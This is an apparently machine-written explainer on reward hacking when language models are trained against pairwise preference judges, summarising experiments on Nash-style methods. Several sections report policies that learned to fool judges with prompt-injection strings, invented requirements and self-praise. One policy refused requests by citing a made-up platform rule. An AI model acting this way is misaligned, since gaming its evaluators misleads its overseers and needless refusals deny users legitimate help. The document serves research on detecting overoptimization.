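# Exploitation of pairwise preference oracles in game-theoretic training of language models

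## What is a pairwise preference oracle, and how is a model trained against it?

A pairwise preference oracle is whatever judges which of two responses is better while a language model is in training. It can be a small neural network, a large language model instructed to act as a judge, or a person. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, whereas most people can choose between two answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns these comparisons into a scoring function, called the reward model, and then trains the language model to score highly. A known weakness of this method is that the language model finds answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. A newer family of methods omits the scoring function. These methods treat the comparisons as the payoffs of a game between two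 language models and look for a model that no other model beats. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents reward hacking.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of a forum post, and the two candidates are y and y'. A scalar reward model scores each summary separately, say 1.3 for y and 0.4 for y'. These scores have no unit or natural zero, so only the difference between them is meaningful. A pairwise oracle takes the prompt and both summaries together and returns the probability that y wins the comparison, written P(y ≻ y'). If the oracle gives only a verdict ("1" or "2"), then P(y ≻ y') is the share of verdicts that would go to y over many repeated queries.

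One of the two has to win, so

P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1,

and any answer has probability 1/2 against itself. The theory takes this identity for granted. A real network that reads two texts one after the other can violate it, and the bias that results is a problem of its own.

The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that connects the two kinds of signal. It sets

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

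is the logistic function and r is the scalar reward. In the example the difference is 0.9, which gives P(y ≻ y') ≈ 0.71. So any reward model can serve as a pairwise oracle. The converse fails, because under Bradley–Terry the differences have to add up: once r(y₁) − r(y₂) and r(y₂) − r(y₃) are fixed, so is the outcome of y₁ against y₃. A general oracle has no such constraint and can even contain cycles.

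Cycles can arise even when every rater is sensible. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), one of the founding papers of the game-based approach, gives an example with three answers and three types of rater in equal numbers. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first type always picks y₂ over y₁, the second y₁ over y₃, and the third y₃ over y₂. Across all raters, y₂ beats y₁ with probability 2/3, because a third of them always choose it and the rest split evenly. By the same arithmetic, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with probability 2/3. No reward function can represent these preferences, because it would need r(y₂) > r(y₁) > r(y₃) > r(y₂).

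Maximizing reward and maximizing wins can also lead to different policies when the preferences contain no cycle. In another of their examples, the rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2, Bradley–Terry holds exactly, and the only restriction is that the policy (the language model in training) must give the first answer twice as often as the second. The highest average reward comes from giving the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third. But a policy that always gives the third answer beats this one about 50.5% of the time. The second answer's large reward raises the average a good deal, but an answer can gain at most one win from each comparison, however large its reward.

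### Who or what does the comparing

The oracle that takes the least compute is a small trained preference model. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used one called PairRM, which has about 0.4 billion parameters, to train language models with 7 and 8 billion. PairRM reads two answers and returns a relative score, which the logistic function turns into a probability. The score for answer A over answer C need not equal the score for A over B plus the score for B over C, so PairRM is a general preference model in the sense above. Munos and colleagues trained a larger preference model, with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries.

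An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or score responses, with or without fine-tuning for the task. The prompt can be very short. In the summarization work, it consists of a statement that the model is an expert rater, the text, two summaries, and a request for a 1 or a 2. Newer judges may write out their reasoning before answering. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned judges with and without this reasoning step, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. An LLM judge does not necessarily provide a pairwise signal. Most of the judges in that paper score one answer at a time from 0 to 9, because training with pairwise comparison takes much more compute.

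Human raters are the third possibility. Munos and colleagues describe a version of their method that uses a person's verdict directly in the training update, which avoids the bias an approximate model of human preference would introduce. The obstacle is the number of comparisons. Wu and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts with five answers each, which makes 600,000 distinct pairs, and people would have to be available to judge them as the policy produced the answers. In practice, the oracle in this kind of training is nearly always a model.

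### The preference game

For each prompt, a policy π assigns a probability to every possible answer. The win rate of π against another policy π', written P(π ≻ π'), is the average of the oracle's output P(y ≻ y') over prompts, with y drawn from π and y' from π' for the same prompt. In the preference game, two players each pick a policy and receive its win rate against the other's policy as their payoff. The payoffs sum to 1, so one player gains what the other loses.

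The methods look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π'),

that is, the policy whose worst possible opponent does least damage. Any policy gets exactly 1/2 against itself, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. The minimax theorem, a classical result about two-player games of this type, shows that some policy does guarantee 1/2. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, and that is a Nash equilibrium. In plain words, it is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time according to the oracle.

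For the three types of rater, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the first type is slightly rarer, a reward model will score y₁ slightly above the others, and pure reward maximization will produce y₁ every time, while the equilibrium shifts only slightly from equal thirds. This equilibrium comes from voting theory, where it is a way to treat a population with conflicting preferences fairly. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use its voting-theory name, the minimax winner, in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also point out that when a single reward function explains all the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximizes that reward. The game may still change how training reaches that policy.

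Most versions for language models include a KL penalty. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty charges each player for moving away from a frozen reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. With β as the weight of the penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − β·KL(π, π_ref) + β·KL(π', π_ref).

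The last term accounts for the opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum. Munos and colleagues prove that this version of the game has exactly one equilibrium. They also argue that the penalties help in practice because an oracle is likely to be more accurate on answers like those in its training data, which often come from the reference policy. In effect, they concede that the oracle is not reliable on all answers.

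### One step of self-play

It is infeasible to search all policies for the one that is hardest to beat, so the common approach is self-play, in which the policy's answers compete with each other or with answers from recent versions of the policy. In one step, for one prompt, the training algorithm samples several answers from the current policy and has the oracle compare every pair. Each answer's reward is its average win rate. The algorithm then updates the policy so that answers with a high win rate become more likely and those with a low win rate less likely, and repeats the process with the new policy.

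In this invented example with four answers, each cell holds the probability that the row answer beats the column answer.

| | A | B | C | D | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The textbook update multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(η × win rate), where η is a learning rate, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. If the four answers started equally likely and η = 2, the update would change their probabilities to about 33%, 23%, 25% and 19%.

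The last column always averages exactly 1/2, because every win for one entry in the table is a loss for another. This makes self-play awkward to monitor. Under RLHF, one can at least plot the average reward as it climbs during training, but a policy that plays itself has an average win rate of 1/2 throughout. Measuring its progress requires a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy.

It also shows that these methods have "no scalar reward" only in the sense that an answer has no *fixed* score. Within one step, each answer does get a single number, and the policy shifts towards answers with higher numbers. Swamy and colleagues describe self-play as reinforcement learning with a reward model that depends on the current policy. An answer that won easily earlier in training may only draw later, once the policy produces many answers like it.

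The best-known algorithms vary this pattern:

- Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, compares the current policy's answer with one from a blend of the current policy and the reference policy.
- SPO, from Swamy and colleagues, rewards each sample with its win rate against the policy's own other samples and leaves the update to any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
- SPPO, from Wu and colleagues, moves the log-probability of an answer up or down according to how far its win rate lies above or below 1/2.

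The methods also have different convergence guarantees. For SPO and SPPO, the average of all the policies produced during training approaches an equilibrium, but the latest policy may keep circling around it. For Nash-MD, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game, but the proof covers a policy stored as a table of probabilities, not a neural network, and the version used on language models simplifies the algorithm further. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of equilibrium-seeking as the template for several later methods, so the properties of the approach matter beyond these three.

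### Overoptimization and the gold judge

Overoptimization occurs when a model keeps improving on the training signal while its quality under the intended standard levels off or falls. Some papers, including *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), use the word only when quality falls. Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Observing it requires measuring both quantities at many points during training, which takes a great many human labels if the intended standard is human judgement.

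In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labelling by replacing the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose judgments they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model as well. Because the gold model was a program, they could query it as often as they liked.

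The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Under best-of-n sampling (draw n answers, keep the one the proxy scores highest), the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. This is a parabola with its peak at d = a/(2b). Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b·log d), with different constants. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

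The design carries over to pairwise training with small changes. The preferences of a strong "gold" judge are treated as correct. The gold judge labels comparisons to train a weaker judge, the policy trains against the weaker judge, and the gold judge grades the outcome. Liu and colleagues used this design with gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model, as the gold judge. Such an experiment reveals only where the two judges disagree, so it counts any mistake they share as quality. The policy may also learn to fool the gold judge, as happened in that study.

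### What the founding papers promised

The claim that game-based training helps against reward hacking goes back to a single sentence in the prior work section of *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which lists "the potential to avoid reward hacking" as an advantage of optimizing preferences directly rather than a learned scalar reward. The paper gives no argument for this and does not test it experimentally. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) still cites, as a motive, the risk that condensing preferences into one number could result in reward hacking.

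One argument in the paper could support the claim. A reward model's score for an answer implicitly measures it against the other answers in the training data, so the scores become outdated when the policy changes and produces different answers. An ideal preference model avoids this problem because the probability that a person prefers y to y' doesn't depend on where the two answers came from. But this describes a perfect model with unlimited data, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge. They add that with finite data, the model's quality depends on how much data there is near the answers being compared. Exploits are most likely where data is sparse, so the argument fails in roughly the cases where it would be needed.

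They also report a suspected case of this problem. One of their policies, trained only against the fixed reference policy, beat that policy in 94% of comparisons but the RLHF baseline in only 15%, as judged by PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model. They suggest "preference hacking", meaning that the policy had overfitted to the oracle's judgements against this one opponent. Their own results don't fit this explanation well. The policy was trained to maximize the KL-penalized win rate against the reference policy, but it reached only 0.933 on that objective, while the self-play policy reached 0.981. A policy that had learned to exploit the oracle should have scored higher than the self-play policy, so this one may simply have trained badly.

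Swamy and colleagues instead claim robustness to preferences that are intransitive, noisy or "non-Markovian" (dependent on a whole sequence of actions in a way that no sum of step-by-step rewards captures). None of these is a mistake that a policy could exploit. The experiments also support the claim about noise less strongly than the abstract states it. When they flipped some of the oracle's verdicts at random, SPO matched reward modelling in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. They attribute this to SPO having no learned model to average out the noise. Random flips are the harmless kind of error because they cancel out over enough comparisons, whereas more comparisons do not remove an oracle's consistent bias towards a certain kind of bad answer. The experiments used small discrete problems and simulated control tasks, with preferences computed from known rules, and the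 paper leaves uncertainty in learned preferences to future work.

Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO did not suffer from overoptimization, because PairRM remained useful after three rounds of training. When PairRM picked the best of 16 answers from the finished model, the length-controlled win rate (adjusted for the length of the answers) on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by another 3.6 points. This shows that PairRM's choices still carried information. They also report results for IPO, another method that they say can reach the Nash equilibrium. After the third round, PairRM preferred IPO's answers to SPPO's, but on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, IPO had a length-controlled win rate of 20.1% and SPPO 28.5%. Wu and colleagues believe that PairRM favors long answers and that IPO was exploiting this.

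The founding papers offer a hope, some theorems that assume the oracle is right, and one apparent exploit. Comparisons should give some protection because a win rate cannot exceed 1. An outlier answer with an enormous reward can dominate an average of rewards, but it can win each comparison only once. But an answer that wrongly wins every comparison still earns the highest possible payoff.

A preference model that can represent any pattern of preferences may also have more errors for an optimizer to exploit. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a toy case with K answers whose true preferences follow a scalar reward. A reward model can pool the K − 1 comparisons that involve a given answer, whereas an unrestricted preference model learns each pair separately. With the same number of labels, the upper bound on the preference model's worst error is larger by a factor of about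 √K. These are bounds rather than measured errors, and the case suits reward models.

All the guarantees in this section hold only according to the oracle, which is usually a network trained on a limited set of comparisons. The preference model of Munos and colleagues agreed with human raters on about 78% of its test pairs, and those were pairs on which the raters were confident. If a policy trains until nothing can beat it under such an oracle, some of what it has learned may be how to exploit the oracle's errors rather than how to give better answers.

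## Do models overoptimize a pairwise oracle as they do a scalar reward?

Models do overoptimize pairwise oracles. In each of three sets of experiments, training against a pairwise oracle produced answers that the oracle preferred but that were no better, or plainly worse, by some other standard. It is much less clear whether this happens sooner or does more damage than with a scalar reward, because none of the experiments changes only the form of the oracle.

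### A judge that was right on 90% of test pairs

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained two judges to compare answers, using pairs from Tulu 3, a public collection of preference data, that the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, had labelled. Both judges started as Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. One learned to give its verdict immediately, while the other learned to write out its reasoning first. The second judge was trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and then trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

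On held-out pairs from the same collection, the non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 90.0% of the time, up from 79.8% before fine-tuning, and the reasoning judge agreed 94.8% of the time, up from 85.0%. Both fine-tuned rates are well above the roughly 78% agreement with human raters that the preference model of Munos and colleagues reached, though a single language model is probably easier to predict than a group of people.

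Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the policy produced eight answers, and each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the other seven. This is essentially the SPO recipe of Swamy and colleagues. They updated the policy without a KL penalty, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. To track progress, they had both the training judge and the gold judge compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

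Training with the non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. The policy kept improving against GPT-4o according to the training judge, but the gold judge eventually rated its answers worse. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with scalar reward models.

A policy can exploit a judge that is right nine times out of ten because that accuracy was measured on answers that a pool of other models generated before training, and training changes which answers the judge compares. Suppose that one in a thousand of the policy's answers has a feature that makes the judge prefer it to any answer without the feature, and that the judge is equally likely to prefer either answer in all other comparisons. Only about 0.2% of random pairs would contain an answer with the feature, so an accuracy test would barely detect the flaw.

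Training would favor the feature from the first step. If a share p of the answers has the feature, those answers have an average win rate of 1 − p/2, and the rest have 1/2 − p/2. The gap is 1/2 for any p. The textbook update multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η × win rate), so the odds of the feature grow by a factor of e^(η/2) at every step. With η = 2, half of all answers have the feature after seven steps and 99.9% after fourteen.

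By the same arithmetic, a scalar reward multiplies the odds by e^(ηΔ) at each step, where Δ is the gap in reward and has no upper limit. A gap of 5 would take the feature from 0.1% of answers to 96% in a single step. The upper limit on win rates therefore slows an exploit down, which leaves more time to notice it and stop, but training still ends up with the same policy. In practice this advantage may be small, since algorithms such as GRPO rescale scalar rewards within each group.

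### Answers that deceive the gold judge

The policy trained with the reasoning judge appeared successful. The gold judge rated it highly against GPT-4o, and it did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The benchmark has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 "hard prompts" on topics including software engineering and mathematics. Its scores come with and without "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting.

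| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, adjusted | Hard prompts, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge (8B) | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring reasoning judge (4B) | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

These numbers are implausibly good. o3 was one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models when it came out in April 2025, and an 8-billion-parameter model does not match it on hard programming problems after some further training on general prompts. The last row is a more realistic guide, since a related Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters scores 8.2 on the hard prompts.

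Liu and colleagues read the policy's answers and found text written for the judge, including many strings that imitate the end of a document. These strings are a form of prompt injection (text disguised as part of the judge's instructions or input). The answers also restated the user's request with extra requirements, which they then met, and repeatedly praised their own quality. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own and mark the other answer down for missing them.

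The trick with the requirements suits a pairwise judge especially well because an answer can gain by making the other answer look worse, whereas an answer scored on its own can gain only by looking better. The policy did this without any control over what the other answer contained. The judge's instructions to check for answers crafted to win, and to treat them as very poor, offered little protection.

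Style control corrects for only a small part of this. It lowers the policy's score by 8.4 points on creative writing and 11.0 on the hard prompts, which leaves the policy just behind o3 on both.

This policy did not overoptimize by the experiment's measure, because the gold judge's rating rose along with the training judge's. That measure assumes the gold judge is correct, but it was wrong here, because a person who asked for help with code would not want an answer padded with invented requirements and self-praise. The more accurate judge prevented the kind of failure that the gold judge could detect, but the policy learned another kind that both judges wrongly favored, as did GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

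### The same experiment with scores

The scoring judges in the same paper are a useful comparison because the gold judge, data source and training algorithm are the same. Liu and colleagues trained non-reasoning judges of four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and used each to train three policies. Most of the policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but the gold judge's scores for all the policies rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented the fall. The researchers also tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, using the largest judge and the Llama policy, and these didn't prevent it either.

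When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The speedup suggests that the policies had discovered a new strategy. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge got full marks by refusing to help. It declined the request, cited a platform rule that it had made up to fit the request, and added an assessment that called the refusal correct. All of the more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected used this strategy. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to add warnings about the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

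So the outcome depended on how the judge had learned to reason and hardly at all on whether it scored or compared answers. With either format, training against non-reasoning judges led to reward hacking that the gold judge could detect, while training against reasoning judges led to misleading answers that the gold judge rated too highly. A judge's agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted which result would follow. The table below gives this agreement for several scoring judges as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

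| Scoring judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning first | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning first | 89.3 | Rose |

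The judge with the highest agreement in the table belongs to the first group of failures, while the one with the lowest agreement produced a policy that the gold judge rated highly. The last two judges differ from the others in that they had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning makes the judge more effective. But a judge that imitates another's reasoning may also pick up its blind spots, so the same answers would mislead both. These explanations could both be true, and the deceptive answers make the second hard to dismiss.

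The Arena-Hard scores are a poor basis for ranking the two kinds of judge. On the hard prompts the pairwise policy scored 86.2 and the scoring policy 39.1, but this gap doesn't establish that comparisons teach a policy to deceive more effectively. The pairwise judge had twice as many parameters, and Arena-Hard also works by comparison, so it tested the pairwise policy on very nearly the task it had trained for. The pairwise result also comes from a single base model, and the choice of model clearly matters, since Llama was the only one of the three base models whose scoring policy reached 39.1.

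The experiment also can't test the best argument for comparisons, which is that they limit the reward for a win. The scores are capped at 9 and GRPO rescales both kinds of reward, so an outlier could not dominate the average under either judge.

### Longer answers and more lists

A test of that argument needs an ordinary reward model, whose output has no upper limit. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, used one. Their main purpose was to test two methods of their own, P3O and PRPO, which make the policy cautious where the preference data is thin. As baselines they trained policies with three existing methods:

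- REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, maximized the score from a scalar reward model.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trained the policy directly on the human comparisons, with a loss that follows from the Bradley–Terry model and makes the policy its own implicit reward model.
- Nash-EMA trained the policy to win comparisons under a pairwise preference model.

Nash-EMA, from Munos and colleagues, trains the policy against an exponential moving average (EMA) of its own earlier versions. Depending on the averaging, the opponent can range from the current policy, as in plain self-play, to the fixed model from which training started.

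The comparison covers two tasks. In the first, a policy with 770 million parameters summarized forum posts, and the reward model and preference model had 3 billion parameters each. In the second, the policy played a helpful assistant in dialogues that Anthropic had collected, and all three models had 8 billion parameters each. For each task, the reward model and preference model learned from the same human comparisons. Gupta and colleagues tried KL penalty weights from 0.00001 to 10 for each baseline and kept the one with the best results. Gemini 1.5 Flash evaluated each policy by comparing its answers with those of the reference policy, showing each pair in both orders.

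On summarization, the two online baselines, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA, kept improving on their training objective while their win rates under Gemini levelled off below those of P3O and PRPO. DPO peaked and then got worse. All three baselines wrote clearly longer summaries than those in the human data, while P3O and PRPO settled at about the length that people had preferred. Overoptimization was clearest in REINFORCE with a weaker KL penalty. The reward model preferred its summaries to the reference policy's almost every time, but their win rate under Gemini fell throughout training.

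On helpfulness, by contrast, Nash-EMA did about as well against the reference policy as P3O and PRPO, and it was the only baseline they did not beat in direct comparisons. Yet its answers, like those of REINFORCE, were 40 to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly all of its answers as lists, a far higher share than in the preference data, while Nash-EMA used lists in just over half.

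In one of the dialogues that Gupta and colleagues chose as illustrations, a user has asked about the biggest lake in the world, received a link to some photos, and says thank you. The reference policy replies that they are welcome, while the Nash-EMA policy replies with a paragraph on the location, area and depth of the Caspian Sea.

Gemini approved of such answers because its instructions for this task asked only which response was more helpful. Under those instructions it favored long answers and lists, as did the preference model used in training. When Gupta and colleagues told Gemini to prefer helpful answers that were "not overly verbose", Nash-EMA and REINFORCE did far worse, and P3O and PRPO now easily beat Nash-EMA. On summarization, the instructions had asked for "very short and high quality summaries" from the start. This difference in wording may account for much of the contrast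 between the tasks, with Gemini penalizing Nash-EMA's long responses on summarization but rewarding them on helpfulness.

This set of experiments is the most informative of the three for comparing scalar and pairwise oracles, and it shows a modest advantage for Nash-EMA. The Nash-EMA policy wrote half of its answers as lists, while the REINFORCE policy wrote nearly all of its answers that way. But the answers of both policies grew by about the same amount, and Nash-EMA had no clear advantage on summarization. An upper limit on the payoff did not stop the policy from exploiting a preference for length. That makes sense, because such a preference can affect training without enormous rewards if it tips many comparisons in the same direction.

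### SPPO after its third round

Wu and colleagues stopped training after three rounds and found no sign of overoptimization. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) repeated the training for nine rounds with the same base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the same oracle, PairRM. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers with its own. Length is in characters.

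| Round | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| 1 | 26.36 | 24.04 | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.38 | 27.43 | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.17 | 29.75 | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.45 | 30.20 | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.93 | 30.11 | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.03 | 30.99 | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.46 | 28.25 | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.94 | 28.26 | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47 | 28.57 | 3,402 |

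The original experiment stopped after the third round, when the length-controlled win rate was at its peak. The win rate then drifts down with further training, and by the eighth round it has lost more than half of its gain. Tang and colleagues point to the decline by the fifth round, but a drop of 1.2 points means little in a single run. The drop after the sixth round is much more convincing.

The raw win rate declines less. It peaks at the sixth round and ends only about one point below its third-round level, while the answers become 66% longer. Someone who saw only the raw rate could conclude that training had stopped helping but was doing no harm. Even the length-controlled rate stays well above its starting point throughout, so the policy loses only some of its improvement. This is much less severe than the collapse under the non-reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues.

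Tang and colleagues hypothesize that overoptimization of PairRM caused the decline. This is reasonable because PairRM is small and SPPO has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When they added such a penalty, the length-controlled win rate after three rounds rose to 35.4%. Still, the table doesn't include PairRM's own judgments, so it shows that quality fell but not whether PairRM continued to favor the newer answers. Reusing prompts could also have caused the decline. To prevent overfitting, the experiment divided about 60,000 prompts into three parts and used one part per round, so from the fourth round on the policy was presumably training on old prompts. It wrote new answers to them each time, which should limit the harm, but the improvement stopped when the fresh prompts ran out.

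The long run also used only one base model. On two others, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, SPPO was still improving when those runs ended at the third round.

### What a matched comparison would have to hold fixed

To test whether a pairwise oracle is harder to exploit than a scalar one, an experimenter would train both from the same network on the same comparisons, then optimize the same starting policy against each. The experimenter would grade the resulting policies by a common standard at equal KL distances from the starting policy, because a policy that has moved less has had less opportunity to find exploits. If the policy trained against the pairwise oracle looks less overoptimized after 10,000 steps, it may just be learning more slowly.

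Two policies trained with the same KL weight can end up at very different distances from the reference policy, so reporting the weight doesn't replace measuring the distance. The best weight depends on the scale of the objective that the penalty is weighed against, and a win rate between 0 and 1 has a different scale from a reward. In Gupta and colleagues' summarization experiment, REINFORCE worked best with a weight of 0.1 and DPO with 1.

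Some existing results match part of this design. The oracles for REINFORCE and Nash-EMA had the same size and training data, but the KL weight was chosen for the best evaluation result, so the distance was not controlled. P3O and PRPO come closer in another respect, since both train the policy to win comparisons and use the same kind of caution to suppress exploitation. P3O uses a general preference model, while PRPO derives win probabilities from a scalar reward through the Bradley–Terry formula. P3O did better, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence for general preference models. The result suggests that training against a pairwise model can work better when something else limits exploitation, but it leaves open how the two would compare without that protection.

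For Mistral-7B, we can instead hold the oracle fixed and compare training methods. Wu and colleagues also trained the model with repeated rounds of DPO, using PairRM to choose the better answers. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.8% to 24.2%, then fell to 22.3% in the third round. With SPPO, the win rate was still rising in the third round, both in their run and in Tang and colleagues' repetition. This is some evidence that game-based training delays the decline, but it is weak because it rests on one model and a two-point drop, and because DPO differs from SPPO in more than its implicit reward.

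With matched data, one could fit the curve that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, d(a − b·d), to each oracle. A higher value of a would mean that the oracle gives better guidance at the start, and a lower value of b would mean that its guidance deteriorates more slowly as the policy moves away from its starting point. If comparisons resist reward hacking, the pairwise oracle should have a lower b. The results so far mostly concern the final policy's quality, which depends on both constants and on when training stopped.

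A pairwise oracle could also resist overoptimization better than a scoring judge of the same size but worse than one that uses the same computing power. With eight answers per prompt, a scoring judge makes eight assessments, while a pairwise judge has 28 pairs to compare. Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they did not attempt larger pairwise experiments. A developer could use that extra computing power to run a bigger scoring judge, and among the non-reasoning judges, the bigger ones took longer to exploit.

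## Does comparing two answers give a more reliable signal than scoring one?

Comparing two answers gives a more reliable signal in mathematics and programming, where models that read both answers pick the better one more often than models that score each answer separately. On ordinary chat, the two do about equally well. But if quality follows a single scale, a pairwise model can need many more labels to learn it. Judges that compare answers also give more weight to differences unrelated to quality than judges that score answers separately.

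### The cost of learning each pair separately

The √K penalty for unrestricted preference models in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, a paper mainly about searching for an oracle's errors, comes from a short derivation. Take one prompt with K possible answers, which make M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and collect n labels for each pair. Suppose the true preferences follow a scalar reward in the simplest possible way:

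P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) = 1/2 + rᵢ − rⱼ.

This has a straight line where the Bradley–Terry model has the logistic curve, so simple averages are enough to estimate the rewards.

An unrestricted preference model estimates each win probability as the share of that pair's n labels that went to yᵢ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random outcomes strays from its expected value, gives a probability of at most 2e^(−2nα²) that one such estimate is off by α or more. Any of the M estimates could be the bad one, so the probability that at least one is off by α or more is at most 2M·e^(−2nα²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for α shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate is off by more than

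√( log(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

A scalar model estimates one reward per answer. Its estimate of rᵢ is the sum of (yᵢ's share of the labels against yⱼ − 1/2) over all the other answers, divided by K. Each reward now draws on n(K − 1) labels instead of n. The same steps, with an allowance for errors in both rewards, give a bound of

√( 2(K − 1)·log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ).

For large K the second bound is smaller by a factor of order √K. With 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

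| | K = 4 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in total | 600 | 495,000 |
| Bound on the worst error, unrestricted model | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Bound on the worst error, scalar model | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 6.1 |

The difference hardly matters with four answers, but with a hundred, an error of 0.25 could turn a true win probability of 0.3 into an estimate of 0.55, and a policy can exploit that kind of reversal.

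Typical errors in this setting behave much like the bounds. When all the true probabilities are close to 1/2, the standard error of an unrestricted estimate is √(K/2) times that of a scalar estimate, or 1.4 times for K = 4 and 7.1 times for K = 100.

The toy setting is a more serious limitation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the comparisons in real reward-model data are extremely sparse and that the model has to make predictions for new answers. A table of separate estimates can't make those predictions. Actual preference models are neural networks, which apply what they learn from one pair to others, so they pool labels too. But they don't have to pool them in a way that fits a single scale, so the real penalty probably lies between zero and the toy result.

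Self-play also restores some of the pooling. An answer's average win rate against all K answers, itself included, is exactly 1/2 plus the scalar estimate above. So while the policy spreads its probability evenly, the rewards from the unrestricted table match those from the scalar model, apart from the constant 1/2. Errors in individual pairs begin to matter once the policy concentrates on a few answers, because each win rate then depends on only a few entries in the table.

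### Preferences that no scores can fit

The derivation assumes that a scalar reward exists. If it doesn't, the bound for the unrestricted model still holds, but the scalar model has an error that no amount of data removes. In the three-rater cycle of Munos and colleagues, where each winner's probability is 2/3, a scalar model has to put at least one of those probabilities at 1/2 or lower, an error of at least 1/6. The unrestricted model's bound falls below 1/6 at 87 labels per pair, or 261 in total. (What a Nash equilibrium does with such a cycle is a separate matter.)

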